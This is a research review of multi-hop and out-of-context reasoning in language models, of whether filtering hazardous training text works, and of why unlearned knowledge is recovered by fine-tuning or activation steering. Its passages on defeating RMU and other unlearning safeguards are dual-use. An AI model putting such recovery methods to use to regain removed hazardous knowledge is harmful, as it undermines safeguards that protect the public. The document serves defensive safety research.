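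To produce each token, a model passes the text through a stack of layers in a fixed order (32 layers in Llama 3 8B). Suppose only layer 10 holds the link between 86 and radon, but the model doesn't compute 86 until layer 20. It can't go back to layer 10 to use the link. If the model writes "86", the next pass starts at the first layer with the number already in the text, so layer 10 can link it to radon.

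### Shortcuts

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a model that has often seen her name near "United States" could give it without finding the year 1984. It could also guess a country that is often the right answer. The researchers checked an older set of two-hop questions about celebrities and found that for 85% of the questions, the first item and the answer appeared together somewhere in one public collection of training text.

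They therefore built a stricter test of 7,232 questions. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and discarded every question whose first item and answer appeared in the same document. When a model answered a question correctly, they repeated the question without the name and excluded it if the model still answered correctly. They also counted only questions for which the model knew both individual facts.

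Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best of the 41 models, answering 8.4% and 7.6% of the questions. With written reasoning, GPT-4o answered 92.8%. The average model scored about three times as high on a similar set of questions without these precautions, so a careless test can greatly exaggerate this ability.

Accuracy varied widely with the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6% of questions correctly when the bridge was a country but 6.7% when it was a year, and GPT-4o answered 84.5% and 5.7%. Only 166 of the questions have a country as the bridge, while 6,975 have a year, so the high scores come from a small sample and the low average mostly reflects the year questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text more often presents facts about countries together or in combination. The bridge in the Tesla question is a number, so that question is probably one of the harder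 ones.

Unlike most models, OLMo-7B has training data that outsiders can check. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions that the model could not answer by guessing and for which it could recall both facts at some point in training. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The first item and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Ordinary pretraining can therefore produce real latent reasoning in a fairly small model, but it rarely did here.

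### Two invented facts

Invented facts make shortcuts much easier to rule out. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all the single facts, each in 30 wordings and always in separate documents. To give the models a chance to learn to combine facts, they also trained them on combined questions for 450 of the pairs, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. They kept the combined questions about the other 243 pairs for the test.

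The models had learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. The researchers could also measure the probability that Llama and a similar model, Qwen 2.5 7B, assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken from another question, so these two models had not made even partial progress that a right-or-wrong score would miss.

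Finding the bridge entity too late can't fully explain this. If training scattered the facts at random over the layers, the first fact would come before the second in about half the pairs, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tested the idea in Llama. They trained only the lower layers on the first facts and only the layers above them on the second facts, so that the lookups could happen in the right order. Accuracy did not rise. In another experiment, they added a training target that rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name in a middle layer. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

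They suspect that the model stores the bridge entity in the wrong form. From "Russ is married to Hay", it learns to output "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. This training doesn't make the internal signal for "Hay" as an output resemble the one for "Hay" as an input, so the second lookup may not work on the result of the first.

### Facts that appeared together

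When Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document, Llama began to answer the combined questions. Inserting a few details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts did little harm, but inserting facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even then, Llama gave the correct answer a higher probability than a random one.

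Whether this counts as combining facts is debatable. The researchers suggest that seeing both facts in one document teaches the model to link Russ directly with Showing. Yang and colleagues would call that link a shortcut and exclude the question. The distinction matters less to a developer, because the model gives the answer either way.

Facts from separate documents can also appear together in training, because training programs usually pack several documents into one sequence. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of small open models on Wikipedia articles, then asked questions that required facts from several articles. When related articles were packed together, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions rose from 62% to as much as 79%. Packing helped only if the model could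 attend to one article while reading another.

But these models wrote out the articles they remembered before answering, so this was not strictly latent reasoning. The result mainly shows that packing related documents together helps a model find the right facts and recall them accurately. Ordinary packing is often random, so two related documents are unlikely to end up in the same sequence.

### One invented fact and one real fact

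Models did much better when only the first fact was invented. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked questions about her favorite language, such as who created it. Llama had already learned many of these second facts in pretraining. The researchers repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, on topics such as countries of birth and programming languages, and tested 63 types of question that combined two facts.

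Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions without written reasoning. If a correct answer required both facts, Llama combined them about 30% of the time when it could recall both. Since Nadia doesn't exist, no pretraining document could have linked her to Scala's creator. This result is probably the clearest evidence that a language model can combine facts it learned separately.

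The result surprised the researchers. Preliminary tests ruled out some simple explanations, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the use of paraphrases. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form that a model can't combine, the mixed pairs should fail too, because one of their facts also came from fine-tuning.

In all 17 sets, however, the invented fact came first and the real one second. Balesni and colleagues did not test the reverse order, in which a model starts from a fact it already knows and needs a newly learned one for the second step. Later experiments suggest that the order matters.

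### People who appear only in single facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, looked for the cause in pretraining. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on them from scratch. They then asked the models two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. A model that was 97% accurate on single facts answered only about 1% of these questions correctly.

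The researchers next divided the people into two groups. For the first group, they added compositional text, which links a person to facts about their friend or enemy. The second group appeared only in ordinary biographies, and its members were friends and enemies only of one another. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else. The table shows results for a model with 124 million parameters.

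| Compositional text in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group | Single-fact accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the friend or enemy | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Doesn't name them | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Both kinds | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Both kinds, also as structured data | 76% | 1% | 82% |

Text that named the bridge entity did not help by itself. Karmim and colleagues suggest that it teaches a direct association between the named people and facts, whereas text without the name resembles the test, in which the model has to work out who the friend is. Nothing they tried helped the second group, even though they used compositional text and single-fact biographies in a 70:30 ratio. The second group's lower single-fact accuracy can't explain its two-hop score of 1%, since the models still knew most of the facts.

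They conclude that exposure to compositional text is necessary for latent two-hop reasoning. This is too broad if it means that the first person in a question must have appeared in such text, because Llama answered some questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, who never had. The two results are consistent if the requirement applies to the bridge entity and its facts. Before Llama learned about Nadia, its training text had probably included many sentences that combined facts about Scala with something else. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, neither the second group nor their friends appeared in any compositional text.

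Part of the improvement in the first group may also come from memory, because the compositional text linked these people to facts about their friends. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts.

### Storing each fact twice

If a model can't return to an earlier layer, it may need a second copy of the same fact in a later layer. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for this second copy by measuring how much information models stored. They invented up to 250,000 people, linked by 17 kinds of relation such as mother or boss, and trained models to answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?"

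With N people and R relations, a model could answer these questions in several ways, which need different amounts of information:

- storing each fact once and using it for both steps takes N × R × log2(N) bits
- storing each fact twice, once for each step, takes 2 × N × R × log2(N) bits
- memorising every two-hop answer separately takes N × R² × log2(N) bits

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, this comes to about 170,000 bits, 340,000 bits and 2.9 million bits (the full calculation also includes the names and some other details). The researchers compared such amounts with the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for simple facts. The results best matched storing each fact twice, but when the models wrote out the intermediate person, they were closer to storing each fact once.

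This evidence is indirect. The models had at most 15 million parameters, and on single facts they stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter, so the comparison relies on a capacity that the researchers did not quite reproduce. The researchers also trained a classifier to find the bridge entity in the models' activations, but it failed.

Their tests with new questions support the same conclusion, though. The researchers left certain people, relations and combinations out of the two-hop training questions but kept the single facts. The results were consistent with a model that can use a fact only in a position where it practised using it. Learning who Bob's mother's boss is as a single fact was not enough for the model to use that fact in the second step.

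A frontier model almost certainly has room for two copies of a few facts, but its training data may lack the text that would create the second copy.

### Why the second lookup fails

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, showed more directly how this happens. They trained an eight-layer model on facts about abstract symbols. The model saw every fact by itself, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, the model did not learn to use it, no matter how long training lasted.

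When a model learns the single fact that element 86 is radon, the number 86 is in the text, so the lower layers can look up radon and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. In the Tesla question, the lower layers are used to find 86, so the upper layers have to look up radon. Learning the single fact didn't train the upper layers to do this.

The researchers checked both parts of this explanation. They took the model's internal representation of a bridge entity from one question and inserted it into another question with the same bridge entity. After enough training, the model still answered correctly, even when the representation came from a fact it had seen only by itself, so the first lookup was working. For single facts, a simple linear formula could also predict the final activations from those in the fifth layer almost perfectly, as one would expect if the upper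 layers only convert a result that the lower layers have already found. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions.

They then trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, supplied as internal activations instead of words. Accuracy on the failing two-hop questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. This is good evidence that the model had failed those questions because its upper layers lacked a usable copy of the second fact.

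Another remedy is a looped model, which runs the same layers twice. Both passes can use the same stored facts, so one copy of each should be enough. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, looping four layers made the model succeed on every type of two-hop question.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that looping is not always enough. They point out that many controlled experiments train a model to predict only the answer to each question, while language models learn to predict every token. They built two separate sets of 500 items and trained models on single facts from both, but on two-hop sentences from only one. Under either kind of training, an ordinary eight-layer model and a simple looped one answered at most 1.2% of the two-hop questions about the other set. The looped model may have failed because it saw relatively few two-hop sentences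 for each single fact; the ratio was several times higher in earlier experiments where looping worked.

Zhang and Chen then designed looped models that feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions answered nearly all the questions when training covered only the answers. When training covered every token, the most successful version reached 78% on average but fell to 49% by the end of training. At that point the models could still answer every single-fact question and usually found the bridge entity, but they were losing the ability to do the second lookup.

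It is unclear why this happens, and the experiment used tiny models and one sentence pattern. But it suggests that further ordinary training can remove a model's ability to combine facts without affecting the facts it has learned.

### More than two steps

Longer chains require much more training data. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 kinds of relation. With 20,000 two-hop questions in the training set, a model answered 99.9% of new ones. It needed ten times as many training questions for three hops and a hundred times as many for four. With fifty times as many, it answered only 6% of the four-hop questions.

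The number of possible combinations seems to be the main reason. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to choose two in a row and 160,000 ways to choose four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. Starting with easier questions and gradually making them harder also reduced the training data needed, though it still grew quickly with the number of steps.

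These models also worked through a chain layer by layer, so longer chains need deeper networks. Large models have many more layers, but natural text is unlikely to contain a huge number of examples for every chain of obscure facts. Without that many examples, none of Karmim and colleagues' models could answer three-step questions, even about people for whom two-step questions had become easy.

### Scale, training text or shortcuts?

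Shortcuts explain much of the gap between models' failures with invented facts and their successes with real ones. Models scored about three times as high when tests took no precautions against shortcuts. But shortcuts can't explain Llama's answers about Nadia, and they probably don't explain scores above 80% on questions that passed Yang and colleagues' filters.

Larger models are somewhat better at combining facts. When both models knew the single facts behind a question, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models on real facts and thought the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning might be closing with scale. However, they could not exclude questions whose combined answers the models had memorised, and many models still got nothing right in most categories.

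Scale alone seems to explain these results less well than compositional training text does. GPT-4o failed on pairs of invented facts as completely as models with seven or eight billion parameters, while one of those smaller models succeeded when the second fact was real. Size also can't explain the difference between countries and years within the same model. Compositional text could explain both results, because well-known facts, particularly about countries, have probably been the second step in many training sentences.

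The two explanations are hard to separate in released models because larger models usually train on more text. A larger model may also need fewer examples to learn to use a fact as a second step, just as it seems to need fewer exposures to learn the fact itself. The experiments that isolate compositional text can't show whether this is true of large models, since the largest model in them had 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would make no difference because no number of parameters can replace a missing training signal. That is plausible for a fact about an invented person, but a large model might learn a more general method of combining facts from the variety of natural text.

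The tests on real facts also include no model newer than the first half of 2025, so today's best models may well do better. To find out why, researchers would have to teach such a model new facts that appear only by themselves, then ask questions that need those facts for the second step. A model that passed could use an obscure hazardous detail in the same way as a well-known fact about a country.

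## Is it enough to filter out explicit statements?

Filtering out explicit statements is enough only when the remaining text doesn't imply the fact and nobody supplies it later. Models can rarely combine two obscure facts without writing out their reasoning, but they have other ways to produce a fact that no training document states. Suppose a filter removes every sentence saying that the Harry Potter characters Ron and Ginny Weasley are brother and sister. The table lists four ways a model could still produce that fact.

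| How the model gets the fact | Example | What an overseer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Combining stored facts silently | It has learned who Ron's and Ginny's parents are, and answers at once | Only the answer |
| Combining stored facts in writing | It writes down both sets of parents, then concludes that they are siblings | The written steps |
| Inferring the fact from hints during training | Many scenes show the two at home with the same family | Nothing, until someone asks |
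| Reading the fact | A user pastes in a chapter, or the model finds one with a search tool | The prompt and the search |

Filtering the training data does not prevent reading. It helps against the other three only if it also removes enough of the supporting facts or hints.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer an unstated fact from hints spread across many training documents. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, "out-of-context" because the hints are not in the prompt when the model has to use them.

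The researchers gave Paris a new name, City 50337, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short documents about it. Each document stated one distance or direction between City 50337 and a known city, for example that Sydney is 16,900 km away. São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos got similar names and documents. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just name a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

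One distance places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A circle around a second city crosses the first circle at two points, and a third circle usually shows which point is right. No single document identifies Paris, so a filter for statements about Paris would find nothing to remove.

The models named the right city 56% of the time, without seeing distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. They also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The food question requires two steps, but the second uses a well-known fact about a country, the kind of fact that models combine best.

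Fine-tuning rewards any change that makes the model give the right distances, and treating "City 50337" much like "Paris" corrects all the distances at once. The models probably learned to do that rather than work through the geometry. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives this explanation some support. Its experiments trained only the internal representations of new symbols, and symbols described as equal ended up with similar representations.

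### Five tasks, with mixed success

The other four tasks used coins, mathematical functions and hidden variables.

| Task | Content of the training documents | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Single distances and directions | Which city a number stands for | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities separated 70% coins from 80% coins in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
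| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a named function | The function's formula | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |

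The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine during training. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, and each document recorded only one.

Treutlein and colleagues usually compared the model's answers with its answers about other names to rule out lucky guesses. They also put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt. The model essentially failed at the locations, coins and parity tasks when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The fine-tuned model therefore probably drew its conclusions during fine-tuning rather than by recalling the documents when asked.

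GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models. On three of them, it was no better at the training task, so it seems to have been better at drawing the inference. The researchers suspect that this ability grows with scale, but caution that the models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

### How closely do these hints resemble filtered text?

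The models had already learned a great deal about Paris, so they only had to connect a new name to it. A model trained on well-filtered data would have no stored description of the hazardous method to connect anything to. The functions task comes closer to discovering something new. GPT-3.5 could state formulas such as x + 883, which had probably appeared rarely or never as a named function in its training data, though adding a number is still a very simple pattern.

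The hints were also unusually plentiful and uniform. Each place had 5,045 documents, all using the same name, with no unrelated web pages in between. The researchers didn't test how few would be enough. In pretraining, hints about an obscure method would be rarer and further apart. If the gain from a hint fades as the gain from a stated fact does, many hints would be too far apart for their effects to add up. Real hints also may not share a name, and the models did poorly on the mixture task, which had no names.

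Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in situations that matter for safety. They also noted that the variety of pretraining data could help a model as well as hinder it. Models are much better now, so their conclusion needs retesting.

### Later tests of inference from training data

Models can also infer patterns in their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options. When asked, some of these models described themselves as risky.

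Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied a different kind of inference called abduction, which means finding the most plausible explanation for an observation, such as inferring from a wet lawn that it rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits but contained no examples of them.

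The researchers then included up to ten example replies in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name. Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only with Pangolin. After seeing replies full of words beginning with vowels, it became less likely to call itself Axolotl. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but they could have described the behaviour from the examples alone.

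In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A copy that had first learned the chatbot descriptions picked up the habit more strongly than a copy that hadn't. So a stored description can help a model learn from later examples even when it can't reliably connect the two by name.

These results suggest that models can infer facts from their training data, but not reliably. They don't show that a model could reconstruct a laboratory method from scattered remarks.

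### Writing the steps down

Models usually succeeded at combining invented facts when they wrote out their reasoning, even when they almost never combined the same facts silently. Allen-Zhu and Li report the same pattern for even simpler operations. Models that could retrieve stored facts flexibly still struggled to classify or compare them unless they wrote the facts down first. Once the facts are in the text, the model can use them like anything else in its prompt.

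Filtering explicit statements is therefore least effective when a model knows all the premises and reasons well in writing. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend adding reasoning data early in pretraining, so that a model prepares to reason with knowledge while it is still acquiring it. Developers who do this to make models more capable may also make them better at combining facts without writing out the steps.

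### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how filtered models perform when given the missing information. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP collection and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one that a non-expert should find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. In the closed-book test the models saw only the question, and in the open-book test they also saw the abstract.

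The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. We should expect this, because filtering removes facts about a subject but leaves the general ability to read. The test also only required finding an answer in a short abstract. That is much simpler than using several papers to solve a problem in the laboratory, so we can't tell from this result how much a filtered model could help with laboratory problems.

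Circuit breaking partly closed the gap. This method trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones, while activations on ordinary text stay about the same. It therefore interferes with both processing and recalling the subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking had trouble answering biology questions even when the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking also made filtered models more resistant to prompts with 16 example questions and answers.

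But none of the defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the model on related text and also supplied the abstract. Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore more useful for a closed service than for an open-weight model.

A model that can't process a subject is also less useful to legitimate researchers, who may want help with a paper they already have. With a filter, they can still get that help.

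### Choosing which premise to remove

If a fact follows from others, a developer can try to remove some of those as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat the choice of which facts to remove as a minimum-cut problem. They draw people or things as points and facts as links between them, and weight each link by the model's confidence in that fact. Their method looks for the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects the two points in the target fact, so it tends to remove facts the model is less confident in.

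The Weasleys make a harmless example. The target is "Ron and Ginny are siblings", and the costs below are invented.

| Supporting fact | Cost of removal |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.6 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.7 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.8 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.9 |

One route connects Ron to Ginny through Arthur, and another connects them through Molly. Removing the lower-weight fact on each route, Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ron, gives a total weight of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. But the fact that Ron's father is married to Ginny's mother remains in the model, and it makes it likely that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Removing Ginny's links to both parents gives a total weight of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and breaks every route, including the ones through the marriage. No choice with a lower total weight does this.

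The model then no longer knows who Ginny's parents are, a fact we had no reason to remove. It also could still make a good guess at the answer from the shared surname, even if it can no longer strictly deduce it.

Common premises also appear in many more documents than an obscure conclusion does, so a filter needs higher recall to remove them. Keeping a model from learning even one well-known premise may be harder than removing the rare document that draws the conclusion.

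### The price of removing premises

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, using an invented family network of 100 people. The network had 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They call a fact deeply unlearned if nobody can derive it with these rules from what the model still knows.

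For each target, they looked for sets of facts that would achieve this and from which no fact could be left out. More than half of the targets had between 6 and 17 such sets, and removing a single target could mean removing more than ten facts. Choosing the best set is computationally hard even when all the rules are known, as they never would be for real biology.

The researchers then applied four unlearning methods to 55 targets, one at a time, in models with up to eight billion parameters. Removing only the target was easy, but no method could remove at least 80% of a suitable set and also preserve 80% of the other facts on average. The damage was greatest close to the target, with other family relationships damaged more than birthplaces and jobs. If the same is true in biology, unlearning would mainly damage the useful knowledge nearest to the hazard.

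Wang and colleagues tested larger models on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, choosing those with the most supporting routes. The table gives their results for a method that makes the model's original answers less likely while training it normally on other facts. "Routes broken" is an average score from 0 to 1. A route scores 1 if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is proportional to how much confidence the model has lost in the weakest fact. "Nearby facts kept" is the share of related questions on which the model's answer did not change.

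| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B: routes broken | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby facts kept | Gemma4-31B: routes broken | Gemma4-31B: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |

The minimum cut gives a better compromise here, but not always. When the researchers simply trained Qwen to make errors on the chosen facts, it kept 75% of nearby facts with the minimum cut and 71% when they removed all the supporting facts. The average score with the minimum cut also fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the routes to the additional targets. For Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, compared with 2,794 in a reference map of the novels.

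The score is also limited because it tests whether the model still knows the premises, but not whether it would put them together.

### Indirect questions about unlearned facts

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, did test models with questions that require reasoning. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, covers facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books and has six kinds of indirect question. They applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and calculated

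forget quality = 1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before unlearning

A forget quality of 100% means the model lost all its correct answers, and a negative value means it improved. The table shows results for two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the original answers less likely. PALU flattens the probabilities of the most likely words at the start of a sensitive answer.

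| Type of question | NPO | PALU |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the fact | 71.9% | 21.0% |
| Following a chain of facts | 60.6% | 11.3% |
| Applying a general rule to a case | 63.0% | −26.0% |
| Asking about the same thing under another name | 59.9% | 76.0% |
| Finding what two things share | 44.3% | 80.6% |
| Eliminating the alternatives | 31.4% | 78.6% |
| Reasoning backwards from a false consequence | 26.8% | 14.6% |

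With NPO, a developer who asked only direct questions would overestimate how much the model had forgotten. PALU's results varied differently, so no single type of question is enough to check every method. None of the methods combined good forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact general reasoning.

A model can answer one of these questions correctly without reconstructing the fact from other knowledge. One question asks on which continent a man named Louis Joseph held citizenship, after unlearning that targeted his French citizenship. A model could answer "Europe" because it still stores his citizenship and only the direct answer is blocked, or it could guess from his name. An elimination question narrows the choices further. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that unlearning is incomplete than that missing facts are easy to derive. A filtered model that never learned his citizenship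 has no stored fact to recover, so it can only work out the answer or guess.

### What a derivation still requires

Even if the training data contains every premise, a model has to find the relevant ones among millions of others, and someone has to ask a question that leads to them. Asking whether Ron and Ginny are siblings makes this easier because the question already names the two people and the relationship to check, but someone who doesn't know that a method exists can't ask the model to confirm it.

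Errors also accumulate. If a procedure has ten steps and a model independently gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time, so this protection shrinks quickly as models improve. A user who can test intermediate results can also correct mistakes.

Removing a whole subject makes a fact harder to derive than removing individual sentences does, because it also removes many of the premises. O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford used broad filters like this, which also removed useful biology or medicine but left premises from other subjects, such as ordinary chemistry.

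On a closed service, monitoring can address part of the remaining risk, because the company can check prompts and search results as well as the model's written reasoning. But each step of a derivation may look harmless, so the monitor has to recognise where the steps lead. When a model infers a fact from hints in its training data, there are no written steps to check. However, the models in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments could often state what they had inferred when asked directly, so testers may find such knowledge if they know what to ask about.

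## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

Unlearned knowledge comes back quickly because the usual methods leave most of it in the model. They change how the model responds to text about the target subject, and a little further training can reverse that change. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers retrain an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then test it on others that were not in the retraining data.

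### Two ways to make a model forget

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, is ordinary training in reverse. It raises the loss on the forget set (the text a developer wants the model to forget), so the original words become less and less probable. Used alone, this soon damages everything else the model can do. Developers therefore usually combine it with ordinary training on a retain set of harmless text:

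L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

This combination is called gradient difference. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which appeared in the tests of indirect questions above, belongs to the same family but makes smaller updates once the original answers become unlikely.

The other family of methods disturbs the model's internal activations. Its best-known member is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed as the successor to CUT. RMU replaces CUT's contrast between novice and expert prompts with a random direction. It minimises

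L = ‖h(x_f) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

averaged over many texts. Here x_f is a text from the forget set and x_r one from the retain set. The activations of the model being trained, at one chosen layer, are h, and h₀ are those of an untouched copy of the original. The random direction u has length one, and c sets how far to push along it. The first term is small when every text about, say, virology produces the same meaningless activations. The second is small when the model processes harmless text as it did before.

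Every update must steer the activations in the same direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond forgetting* that a new random direction each time would achieve little, because the updates would pull the activations different ways. In their experiments on seven-billion-parameter models, they steered the activations at layer 7 and changed weights in only three layers.

Gradient ascent trains a model to make the right words improbable, and RMU trains it to make its activations useless to later layers. A model can satisfy either objective without losing any facts, because neither measures whether the parameters still link a question to its answer.

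### Failing a test with the answer still stored

Suppose a stored association gives the right answer log odds of 3, which is a probability of 95%. Unlearning adds a suppression that lowers the log odds of every answer on the subject by 4. This answer falls to −1, or 27%, and the model appears to be guessing. If later training removes three quarters of the suppression, the log odds rise to 2 and the probability to 88%, even if that training did not include this fact. For a fact the model never stored, removing the suppression would only return the model to guessing.

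Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a model like this. They taught it the birth years of invented people, training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy on the target birth years fell to 35%, where guessing gives 25%, even though the layers that had learned them had not changed. After retraining on some of those birth years, the model answered 83% of questions about the others correctly.

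Real unlearning seems to work much the same way. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, in which unlearning had cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Changing the model's activations as it ran, but not its weights, raised accuracy to 64.7%, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

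This weakens Li and colleagues' argument that unlearning had changed their model substantially because its activations no longer revealed the answers. Łucki and colleagues had the same difficulty with the RMU model. When they translated the activations at each layer directly into answers, the best layer scored only 31.8%. RMU fills the activations with noise, which makes the answers hard to read from them even when the weights still contain the facts.

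### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If an unlearned model knows the removed facts after being retrained on them, the retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the facts again. The number of updates doesn't settle which, because it is unclear how few would suggest that the old knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger solved this problem by choosing facts that reveal nothing about one another, so retraining on some of them can't teach the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

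They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had truly unlearned the date should end up with weights that are no different, apart from chance. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, then the mutual information between U(θ) and Y must be zero:

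I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the test estimates it from behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Split the independent facts at random into a large group T and a small group V.
2. Apply unlearning to both groups.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Retraining on T gives the model no information about V, so if it then answers questions about V better than chance, it must be using knowledge that was already in its weights. The same unlearning suppressed both groups, so training that reverses the suppression for T tends to reverse it for V as well.

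Deeb and Roger summarise the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might improve its score too.

To see how this works, take 1,000 dates with four options each, 800 in T and 200 in V. The numbers here are invented.

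| Model | Correct answers on V |
|---|---|
| Original, after retraining on T | 160 of 200 |
| Unlearned, before retraining | 56 of 200 |
| Unlearned, after retraining on T | 144 of 200 |
| Never taught the dates, after retraining on T | about 60 of 200 |

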